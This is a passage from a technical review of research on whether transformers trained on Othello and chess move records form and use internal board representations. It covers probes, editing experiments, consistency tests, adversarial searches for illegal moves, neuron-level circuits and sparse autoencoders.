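In all 12 models trained on random games, confusing the probe caused fewer failures overall than random play. It caused illegal moves more often in 11 of the 12, though in one of those by only a tenth of a percentage point. This suggests some link between the probe's board and the legality of moves. The comparison is rough, because a game that stops at a false ending can't go on to an illegal move. The link also looks weak, since in the example above, playing unlikely moves led to nearly twice as many illegal moves as confusing the probe did.

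The point about illegal moves on a correct board is the hardest to dismiss, but it covers only the model's failures. The board could have a causal role in nearly every move even if the model sometimes derives an illegal move from a correct board, for example by failing to account for a blocked path.

The evidence supports the conclusion that the board a probe reads from the last layer has little influence on the move. This is narrower than the conclusion in the abstract, and it leaves open whether the middle layers of these models use a board. Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, so other researchers could test this by deleting pieces at layers 5 to 9, as Karvonen did.

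### Changing the rules of Othello

The edits by Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a readable board may also have no influence because the model may not need it. They trained the same transformer on four versions of Othello and tried to flip the colour of one disc after 20 moves of a real game. In two versions, a player may place a disc next to any of their own without enclosing enemy discs. Two versions have no flipping, so discs keep their colour throughout the game.

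In the table below, a probe score of 1 means the probe reads every square correctly, and 0 means it does only as well as always guessing each square's most common content. The edit scores run from −1, where the model's prediction still fits the real board, to +1, where it fits the edited board. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit method as successful if its score is at least 0.4 and the prediction as a whole improves by at least a quarter.

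| Version of Othello | Linear probe | Vector addition | Gradient descent | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The probe reads the board well in every version, and perfectly in the one where all three methods fail completely. In that version, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The model can predict legal moves without storing colour separately, and the data has no examples of what would happen if a disc had the other colour. A probe on an untrained network also scores 1.000, so the score is not evidence of what the model has learned.

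The results are less clear for the version with adjacent placement and no flips. Legal moves there still depend on colour, yet flipping a single disc fails. No legal game could produce such a board, because the moves played fix the number of discs of each colour. When Brodjian and colleagues flipped two discs of opposite colours, which gives boards a game could reach, the inverse map scored +0.88. It also scored +0.86 on single flips when they trained it only on positions from the same stage of the game. So this model uses something like a board, but the usual methods often miss it, which makes failed edits weaker evidence than successful ones.

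Brodjian and colleagues explain the results through the causal state, a term from computational mechanics for the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible. Training gives a model no reason to keep distinctions that this summary leaves out. The rules of standard Othello are so complicated that few summaries simpler than the board would predict equally well, while simpler rules allow more of them. The explanation fits the results for the four versions, but those results come from one transformer design, and the rules differ in difficulty as well as in what a model needs to remember.

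The same methods gave a different result outside board games. Brodjian and colleagues also trained transformers on a simulated world in which two discs move at constant speed and the model receives only a row of pixels. Probes could read the discs' positions, but pushing the vector along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the model's next prediction. Using the inverse map did move them, apparently by writing part of the next image into the vector. The researchers take this as a sign that the model predicts images without first computing the discs' positions.

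All of these edits concern the next prediction. After another move, the model recomputes the board from the record and the unedited vectors of earlier moves, so an edit does not automatically carry over. Brodjian and colleagues found that an edit can persist if they also rewrite the history the model uses.

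## Testing whether the model keeps to the rules in every game

Editing experiments show that a board representation in the model's middle layers affects its next move in ordinary games, but they do not show whether that representation stays correct in every game. A high legal-move rate does not show this either, because a model can produce legal moves while representing the wrong position, or no position at all.

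*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever moves came before. It stores nothing about the board, yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

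Chess has milder cases. White has the same 27 legal moves after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 as after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6, although Black's knight is on a different square. A model that confused the two positions could still get a perfect score on White's next move. The mistake would matter only on Black's turn. After 3.a3, for example, Black can play Nd4 with the knight on c6 but not with the knight on f6.

Vafa and colleagues build their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. It implies that for any two different states of a finite system, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. That continuation may be several moves long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference. They also prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it distinguishes legal from illegal next moves after every possible record. As the Connect-4 example shows,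 a model that is right 99% of the time may be far from meeting this standard.

### Compression and distinction

The compression test uses pairs of records that lead to the same position, such as these:

- 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6
- 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5

Both game records lead to the same position, so White has the same 27 legal moves after each, Black has the same replies to each of those moves, and so on for the rest of the game. The exceptions are draws by repetition and by the fifty-move rule, which depend on earlier moves. A model that tracks the position should therefore allow the same continuations after both records.

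Transformers give every move some probability, however small, so the test needs a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The test then has four steps:

1. Give the model one of the two records and let it continue the game, using only moves it accepts.
2. Put the same continuation after the other record and check whether the model still accepts every move.
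3. Repeat this with 30 continuations.
4. Score the pair 1 if every move passes, and 0 if any move fails.

Suppose the model gives 3.Rg1 a probability of 1.2% after one record and 0.8% after the other. If 3.Rg1 appears in any of the 30 continuations, the pair scores 0, even if the model represents every piece on the right square after both records.

The distinction test compares pairs of records that lead to different positions and gives two scores. Some continuations, like 3.a3 Nd4 above, are legal after one record but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first record and rejects after the second. Precision is calculated from the continuations that the model accepts after only one of the records, and is the share of them that are legal after that record and illegal after the other.

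Both tests use only the model's output, so they give evidence about whether it tracks the game correctly, but not about whether a probe can decode a board from its activations or whether the model uses that board.

### The two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT from 2022, one trained on championship games and one on random games. They took the test positions from 1,000 new random games.

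| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A model with the exact rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games scores nearly perfectly on every test, which is strong evidence that it represents the game consistently, at least for positions from random games. The model trained on championship games does no better than an untrained one on compression.

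The test behind that 0.00 is stricter than it looks, partly because of the 1% cut-off. In a position with ten legal moves, the random-game model gives each about 10% and the illegal ones almost nothing, so the cut-off falls in a wide gap between them. The championship model learned from players who avoid bad moves, so it gives many legal moves a probability close to 1%. A small difference between two records can move one of these across the cut-off, and one crossing in 30 continuations is enough for a score of 0.

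A model that predicts human moves can also lower its loss by treating the two records differently. Most chess players reach the position in the example by 1.e4 e5. Someone who gets there by 1.Nf3 Nc6 may have different habits, so the move order can help predict what they will play next, even though the board alone determines which moves are legal.

The choice of cut-off can change a model's score considerably. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. For the model trained on shortest routes, the compression score was 0.10 with a cut-off of 1% and 0.70 with a cut-off of one in a million. They note that none of the taxi models scored well on all the measures at any cut-off. They published checks of other cut-offs only for taxi routes, so it is unclear how far the championship Othello model's score would rise with a lower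 cut-off.

The source of the test positions also matters. Random Othello games soon reach boards that tournament players never produce, so these positions resemble the training data of the model trained on random games, but not that of the championship model. They are a fair test of whether a model learned the rules of Othello, but a poor basis for judging what the championship model represents in the games it was trained to predict.

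### Forced detours

Another of their experiments, which needs no cut-off, has the model play out a whole game by always choosing its most probable move. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replace its choice with a different legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranks lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the model never broke the rules.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
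|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random replacement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship model, lowest-ranked replacement | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random-game model, random replacement | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random-game model, lowest-ranked replacement | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the championship model fails immediately once detours begin. The 1.00 on the left, its score without detours, may be more surprising. This model chooses an illegal move in about 5% of ordinary tournament positions, so if its errors were independent, it would complete only about 4% of 60-move games. It completes all of them without detours, probably because playing the moves it ranks highest keeps it in positions most like its training data. If every game also starts from the same point, it may be repeating a single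 game.

With a tenth of the moves replaced, the model makes about 54 moves of its own, and at its ordinary error rate it would finish about 6% of games without a mistake. The measured rates were 5% and 1%. With half the moves replaced, the expected rate is about 20%, and the measured rates were 1% and 0%. The detours therefore lead the model to positions where it makes more mistakes than usual, but its ordinary error rate explains much of the drop in games without a mistake.

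Detours barely change the random-game model's score. It was trained on random legal moves and rates all the legal moves almost equally, so even its lowest-ranked one is not unusual. Garg's test of the same model found 34 illegal moves in 1,000 random games, so about 97% of those games had none, and the model's scores with detours are close to that. The detours confirm that the model is reliable on random games but hardly test it on other kinds of game.

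### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity consider the 1% cut-off arbitrary, so they test soundness instead. A sound model's chosen move is legal every time, but the model can ignore any number of other legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker requirement because theorists have shown that learning a language exactly from examples alone is impossible in general, but learning to produce only valid sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

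The researchers therefore look for legal games in which the model makes an illegal choice. In their experiments, the model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. Each game starts with ten moves taken from a training game, and then one of these opponents takes over as White:

- **Random:** plays any legal move at random.
- **Cooperative:** plays the legal move that the model itself finds most likely.
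- **Detour:** plays the legal move that the model finds least likely, as in the Othello experiment.
- **Board-confusing:** plays the legal move after which a probe misreads the board most.
- **Illegal-move search:** tries out every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

There were 24 models, one for each combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Three sets contained random games. The other three were 500,000 games from Millionbase, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used.

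Half of the models learned to predict the next token. The rest learned to spread their probability evenly over all the legal choices, first over the squares of the pieces that can move, then over the destinations of the chosen piece. The table below calls this objective "all legal moves". In each training position, these models learn which pieces can move, but they learn the legal destinations only for the piece that moved in the game. The table leaves out the models in each half that were also trained together with a board probe, because the probe made little difference.

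The last column is for a variant of the illegal-move search that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. Each attack was repeated from 1,000 openings.

| Training games | Objective | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games lost to the rules, random opponent | Games lost to the rules, illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | next token | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 500,000 random | all legal moves | 95.4% | 97.5% | 100% |
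| 2 million random | next token | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 million random | all legal moves | 98.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | next token | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 million random | all legal moves | 99.9% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | next token | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | all legal moves | 96.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | next token | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
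| 8 million Stockfish | all legal moves | 99.9% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | next token | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| 16 million Lichess | all legal moves | 99.98% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 models is sound. The original illegal-move search, which looks only at the most probable illegal reply, succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of the 12 models trained on random games. It succeeded in about 39% of games against the Lichess model trained to predict the next token. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the more recent LLaMA design, and those were even less sound.

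These results are directly relevant to the claim that the model's board is correct in every game, but they don't show whether the failure was in the board or in how the model used it.

### What counts as a failure

The 97% includes games in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. The original search forced an actual illegal move in 36% to 51% of games against the models trained on 10 million random games, depending on the objective, even though these models play legally 99.9% of the time in ordinary games. Against the next-token model trained on 500,000 random games, it forced an illegal move in 84% of games.

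Predicting that a game ends before checkmate or an automatic draw is barely a mistake for a model trained on human games, because it may be a reasonable guess about what a person would do. About 70% of the Lichess games and 94% of the Millionbase games end this way, usually because someone resigns.

Game length also distorts the comparison between rows. Against a random opponent, the Lichess next-token model's games lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, counting both sides, while those of the next-token model trained on 10 million random games lasted 107. The Lichess model imitates people who are trying to win, so it probably checkmates a random opponent quickly, which leaves it fewer moves in which to make an error.

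The Lichess model played an illegal move in 4.9% of its games, and the other model did so in 9.3%. Each model makes half the moves in a game, and both played roughly two illegal moves per thousand of their own. The Lichess model's much lower failure rate against random opponents therefore comes more from shorter games and fewer failures of other kinds than from a better grasp of which moves are legal.

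The models trained on all legal moves have the opposite problem. They have no preference for good moves, so their games run long. The Lichess version failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent, but only 15.1% of games ended in an illegal move and 1.6% in a wrong ending. The other failures, about three quarters of all games, fit neither category. Balogh and Jelasity removed games longer than 150 moves from the training data and found that many of the models suddenly become extremely unreliable beyond that point. Most of the unexplained failures probably happen after move 150.

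A sudden breakdown at move 150 is a revealing failure of soundness because the rules for moving pieces do not depend on the move number. The cause could as easily be the way the model numbers its tokens as the way it represents the board. The LLaMA models encode token positions differently, and some can still make legal moves after move 150.

### Human games and random games

A model trained on random games does far better on Vafa and colleagues' tests than one trained on human games. In the chess experiments, however, the models trained on large sets of human games resist attack better. The starting positions help reconcile the two results.

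Vafa and colleagues tested both Othello models on positions from random games. Balogh and Jelasity started each game with moves from the model's own training data, so a model trained on human games began in a position that people often reach, and its own sensible replies helped to keep it near such positions. They suspected that this made the Lichess models look more reliable than they were, and replaced the opening with random legal moves. These are the results for the next-token model:

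| Opening | Failures, random opponent | Failures, illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

With 60 random moves at the start, the model fails under attack almost as often as the models trained on random games. Part of the increase may come from the longer openings, which bring the game closer to the 150-move limit, but this hardly explains the large jump after only 20 moves.

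The amount of data also matters, and it differs between the studies. The random Othello set is far larger than the championship set, while the largest random chess set is smaller than the Lichess set. In the chess experiments, training on more games made the models more robust for every kind of game and every objective. Millionbase and random games can be compared only at 500,000 games, where the illegal-move search succeeded nearly every time against every model trained on either set.

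The two studies do agree on one result. With the same 1% cut-off, the moves that Balogh and Jelasity's models accepted overlapped more with the legal moves when the models were trained on random games than when they were trained on human games. Random games teach a model the full range of legal moves, while large collections of human games mostly teach it to choose a legal move in the kinds of positions that people reach.

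### Models that receive the board during training

Models trained only on moves might do badly in strange positions because they never received the correct board. The Chess-World-Model benchmark by Walker and Lyons rules out this explanation by giving its networks the correct position after every move during training. Each position is given as 75 labels: 64 for the contents of the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling, en passant and the move counters.

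The two openings in the compression example would have different labels here. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, two moves have passed since the last pawn move, and after 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 none have. This count only matters for the fifty-move rule, but a network that gets it wrong is marked wrong on the whole position.

The table gives the range of scores across four designs. One is a transformer, and the other three are recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory after each move.

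| Test games | Average length | Exact positions, 17–21 million weights | Exact positions, 35–43 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 69 moves | 99.85–99.94% | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random, cut to the lengths of the human games | 69 moves | 92.5–98.1% | 96.6–99.0% |
| Random, full length | 328 moves | 56.9–70.9% | 61.2–81.1% |

Errors are many times more frequent in games of random moves than in human games of the same length. Gated DeltaNet, one of the larger recurrent networks, got 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 1.29% in random ones. Walker and Lyons checked that every move in the random games, written as a start and destination square, also occurs in the training data, so new moves are not the cause, although the moves do occur in unfamiliar positions.

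Full-length random games are much harder still. The larger transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without an error, but only 4.9% of full-length random ones. Some of this drop may come from the move counters rather than the pieces, because the random games are nearly five times as long as the human ones and their counters reach values that are rare in training. The transformer got about 73% of positions in the random games exactly right, and the rest had on average only about two wrong labels out of 75.

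Like tests of soundness, the benchmark checks whether a tracked board stays correct. Its networks are trained directly on the correct board and don't choose moves, so it can't show whether a model trained only on moves forms a board or uses one. It does show that even direct training on 10 million games does not produce a tracker that works equally well on all legal games.

### Judging a board by the moves it allows

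One wrong label out of 75 can make little difference or make a predicted board useless. A board that is correct except for a missing king matches the real one on 63 of 64 squares, or 98.4%, but can't be used to work out the legal moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that reflects this difference. The score is the share of random sequences of legal moves from the predicted position that are also legal from the real one. If each move has the same chance p of being legal, the score for sequences of m moves is p^m, so even small errors lower it quickly as the sequences get longer.

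The researchers tried this on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it the beginnings of 10,000 Lichess games and asked it to write down the position. With sequences of four moves, the average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest beginnings (5 moves) to about 0.015 for the longest (50 moves). If every move in a sequence has the same chance of being legal, that chance fell from about 88% to 35%.

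GPT-4o was trained on all kinds of text, and its answers depend on the wording of the prompt, so these numbers are weak evidence about a model trained only on moves. The score could still be useful for such models. Researchers could apply it to the boards that probes decode from the larger Chess-GPT model, which are least accurate for the opponent's king. This would help show whether the decoded boards are accurate enough for legal play.

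### How much the failures matter

Adversarial games hardly ever happen in ordinary play, because ordinary opponents don't search a model's probabilities for the move most likely to make it break the rules. The average legal-move rate is therefore a better guide than adversarial results to how often the model will break the rules against a person. But the rarity of adversarial games doesn't support the claim that the model's board is right in every game, because that claim covers rare games too.

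The models also make illegal moves close to normal play. The illegal-move search looks only one move ahead, yet it needed about 50 moves on average to draw an illegal move from the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, and about 20 from the one trained on 500,000. Even the cooperative opponent, which plays the legal moves the model ranks highest, drew an illegal move from the Lichess next-token model in 3% of games and from the model trained on 10 million random games in 6%.

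Another reply is that a model can't learn from human games which bad moves are legal. This explains a good deal of the championship Othello model's low scores for compression and recall, since those tests penalise a model for giving legal moves too little probability. It is a weaker defence of a model that fails on soundness, because a model can be sound without ever playing a bad move, as long as it has another legal move to play. It may not have one when all the legal moves look bad, for example when the king is in check and the only way out loses the queen.

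Training chess models on all legal moves gives them much of the missing information about bad moves. If that gap were the main problem, this training should have made illegal moves rarer. Against random opponents, the Lichess model trained this way made about 2.3 illegal moves per thousand, compared with 1.9 for the one trained on the next token. For models trained on 10 million random games, the same change cut the rate from about 1.7 to 0.9. The extra information seems to help more when the training positions are varied. The comparison is imperfect because a Lichess model without a preference for good moves also strays further from the positions it was trained on.

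The most encouraging evidence is the random-game Othello model's near-perfect scores on Vafa and colleagues' tests. Next-move training can therefore produce a model that treats different records of the same position alike and tells different positions apart, though so far this has been shown only for Othello, with 20 million games, and on positions from random games. Even this model isn't sound, because it made illegal moves in Garg's test. Balogh and Jelasity attacked only chess models, so we don't yet know how often a search for illegal moves would succeed against this one.

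## How the model works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update a board move by move, as a person replaying a game would, because it has 8 layers and a game can last 60 moves. It processes the vectors for all the moves in parallel. When the vector for move 30 reaches layer 4, attention can read the vector for move 29 only as it stands at that layer, before the later layers have updated it. If the model computed each board from the previous one, it could process about one move per layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model would then need 60 layers to replay a full game.

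Working out the board without replaying the game is hard because flips depend on earlier flips. In the game f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5, White's move to c5 captures d5 and e5 because White has a disc on f5, at the other end of the line. That disc was black until White captured it with f4, and that capture worked only because White already had f6. A full game can contain much longer chains of dependent flips.

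### Finding the occupied squares

The model can find the occupied squares without such a chain, because they depend only on which moves are in the record, and attention can collect those in one step.

An attention head's weights are fixed after training, so Nanda and colleagues could compute, without running any games, the vector a first-layer head writes when it attends to the move A4. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". Cosine similarity is −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and usually within a few hundredths of zero for two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, so a head that attends to A4 writes something close to "A4 is not empty".

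To check this on games, they built 4,569 pairs of legal game beginnings that were identical except that one contained A4 and the other had a different move in its place. The outputs of the first-layer heads changed the probe's reading of A4, and which heads did so depended on who had played there. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer, when a vector contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step.

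*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the same model by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), found in a set of 50 games that one first-layer head passes on the previous move and another the move before that. This fits the division by player, since the previous move is normally the opponent's and the one before it the player's own.

The heads tell the players apart by attending to every other move. This works until a player passes, after which the pattern assigns moves to the wrong player. Garg found that just after a pass, the model's error rate is more than 20 times its average. These heads may be part of the reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

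### Discs that changed colour

After the first layer, the model could represent a board that ignores flips, where each disc still belongs to the player who placed it. Garg's classifier, which works from such a board, gets 81% of squares right. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe gets 90.9% right after one layer, so the model has corrected for some flips by then. The model corrects for the rest over several more layers.

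| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares correct (mine, yours, empty), % | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Discs flipped by the latest move, F1, % | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The second row comes from a probe for whether the latest move flipped the disc on a given square. Nobody had expected the model to carry this signal. The earlier edit, which subtracted it for one disc, showed that the model uses it.

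The signal may help explain how the model avoids replaying the game. A disc belongs to whichever player last placed it or turned it over. After c5 in the example, f5 is white because White's f4 was the latest move to change it, and earlier changes to f5 don't matter. If the vector for each earlier move included a list of the discs it flipped, then at a later token the model could find the owner of any disc by looking for the latest flip.

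The list for each earlier move depends on the board at that point. In the early layers the lists are rough, with an F1 score of about 75% after layer 1, so a token that reads them gets a rough board. Both improve together over the later layers. This reading of the two rows is an inference, and Nanda and colleagues call the flipped signal only a hint about the rest of the circuit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes a 2025 analysis by Maar that also found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

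### A rule for one row

Lin and colleagues looked at how single neurons contribute to the board. They worked out one in the second layer in detail. Its rule is:

*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both have discs on them, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The latest move was the opponent's, so the discs it captured should be labeled "yours". A4 is on the edge of the board, and D4 is one of the four squares that start with discs. Once B4 and C4 are full, the row from A4 to D4 has no gaps. If the opponent captured anything along it, B4 and C4 must now belong to the opponent, and D4 nearly always does too.

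But the neuron doesn't detect whether the move captured anything in the row. A4 may have been legal because of a diagonal, while B4 and C4 still belong to the player to move. The neuron then pushes the model's estimate of both squares toward the wrong player. Later layers usually correct the error, but the model takes longer to work out the row.

Even the check for B4 is indirect. A first-layer neuron suppresses the rule's neuron. If B4 occurs earlier in the record, three attention heads switch off that first-layer neuron, which lets the rule apply.

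The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. A programmer would write one procedure for capturing along a line and run it from any square, but the model needs a different neuron, or several, when the same arrangement is shifted by a square. Lin and colleagues found other signs that the model relies on a collection of separate rules. The probe's reading of a square often rises and falls several times in the first five layers, as one would expect if the model were combining many unreliable rules. Some neurons respond mostly to the move number, regardless of the moves played, which is useful because, for example, no one can reach a corner in the first five moves.

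The researchers' best guess is that the model has learned "a bag of independent heuristics" rather than a compact procedure for updating the board. They can't rule out that such a procedure exists alongside the heuristics. One fully explained neuron in the second layer is also a small sample.

### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is much stronger in the later layers, where the model turns the board into a list of legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns, each an arrangement of discs along a line that lets a player move to a particular square. They looked for neurons that respond when, and only when, at least one pattern from a small group is on the board, and found 610 that do this with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. All the patterns in a neuron's group make the same square legal.

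In layers 5 to 7, neurons of this quality cover 75.2% of the patterns, and neurons with an F1 score above 0.9 cover 90.6%. The true coverage is probably higher, because counting the lines on the board gives 1,036 patterns only if the count includes 76 for moves on the four central squares, which are never empty. Without those, 960 patterns remain, and coverage rises to about 81% and 98%.

Lin and colleagues also switched these neurons off one at a time. In layers 4 to 7, this lowered the probability of the neuron's square by an average of only 1.5% and hardly affected other squares. In layer 8 it raised the probability by 15%, so the last layer's neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest this evens out the probabilities, since a model that learns from random games should give every legal move equal probability.

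Singh and colleagues automated the search in 2025. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation for that neuron. The questions cover what is on each square after a move, which square the move filled, and which discs it flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row and trained it on 6,000 games. In layer 6, which they call layer 5 because they count from zero, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

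That is a little under half, and the limit of four questions probably excludes some rule-following neurons. Capturing one disc involves three conditions (an empty square, an enemy disc and one of the player's own discs), and capturing three discs involves five.

Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons, one layer at a time, with the predictions of their trees, and the model still found the legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 6 and 7. So the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute.

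A finer test concerned single moves. For each playable square, they chose two lines that could make it legal, for example a diagonal and a row, and used the trees to find the neurons that respond to one of them. They switched those neurons off in positions where only that line made the move legal, and in positions where only the other line did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the probability of the move fell as follows:

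| The move's probability falls | Legal by the neurons' line | Legal by the other line |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons are clearly specific to their lines, but the abstract's claim of a 5-fold to 10-fold difference is based on the lower two rows. The average drop in probability was only twice as large for the neurons' own line (0.062 against 0.031). In about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must also support it, as Singh and colleagues conclude. Results were worse for the 12 squares around the centre, which they suspect the model handles with more shared mechanisms.

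They also tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 6 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe got 33% of squares right, which they call no better than chance, so they conclude that the representation is unique. But a probe that always answered "empty" would get nearly half the squares right, so 33% is chance only if the three answers count equally. If they do, the test is good evidence that there is no second linear copy, though a nonlinear one could remain.

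### Legal moves before the board

If the model works out the board first and then the legal moves, the full board should be ready at an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. To get a ranking at every layer, they took the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for the 60 squares, and applied it to the vector after each layer.

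From about move 30, the model sometimes works out the legal moves before the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. In the opening, it often works out both in the same layer, perhaps because it has memorised the few possible beginnings.

A single misread disc in a far corner would delay the point at which the whole board counted as correct, without affecting any move. So they also measured when 90% of the squares were right and when the squares that make each legal move possible were right. The pattern was the same under both looser standards.

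Late in the game, simpler rules may be enough. Few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a rule such as "empty and next to several of my discs" will often be right. Guessing also succeeds more often. With four empty squares, three of them legal, a model that tracked only which squares were empty would still pick the right three by chance a quarter of the time.

The board still affects the model's moves at this stage, since editing it after move 30 changes them to match. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have several circuits for finding legal moves, some of which don't use the board. Or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and refine it later using the board. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the neurons described above, which promote moves over several layers, starting before the board is complete.

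The one-layer model that Hazineh and colleagues trained makes legal moves about 95% of the time without using its internal representation of the board, so rules of thumb alone can produce mostly legal moves in Othello. Reaching 99.9% seems to require using such a representation.

### Chess boards

Chess needs a different computation from Othello. The latest move that involved a square determines what is on it, so a model could work out most of the board with attention alone. But because PGN usually omits the starting square, the model needs the knights' positions to identify which square a move such as Nf3 leaves empty.

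In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposed an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer computes the board from PGN records. Most detailed work on circuits is still about Othello.

### Features found without labels

Probes and decision trees find only what researchers think to look for. The mine/yours encoding is a warning here, because the first linear probes failed when they had the wrong labels. A sparse autoencoder avoids labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's vector x as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

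x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The d's are the directions, b is a constant vector, and the f's are the strengths, which are never negative. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Each direction is called a feature, and after training, researchers try to work out what it means.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on the 8-layer Chess-GPT, using the vectors after layer 6. Each autoencoder learned a list of 4,096 or 8,192 directions, called features. Some features matched simple facts about the board, such as a knight on f3, and others matched more abstract ones, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

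They scored the autoencoders in two ways. *Coverage* takes each fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", finds the single feature that best detects it, and averages the F1 scores. *Reconstruction* tries to recover the board from all the features together. It uses any feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it signals a particular piece on a particular square. These are the best results:

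| Score | Autoencoder, untrained model | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders are trained without board labels but recover most of the board, though almost none of it from an untrained model. They do worse than probes, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders miss some of the information in the vectors.

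The autoencoders' two scores show that few features stand for one piece on one square, yet the features together give nearly the whole board. Features that each signal a common arrangement of several discs would produce this result. When such a feature is active, it reliably indicates what is on each of those squares, but it is inactive in most positions where any one of them is filled. This looks much like the rule for A4, B4 and C4. It could also be an artefact, since the penalty on the strengths favours combining things that often occur together into one direction.

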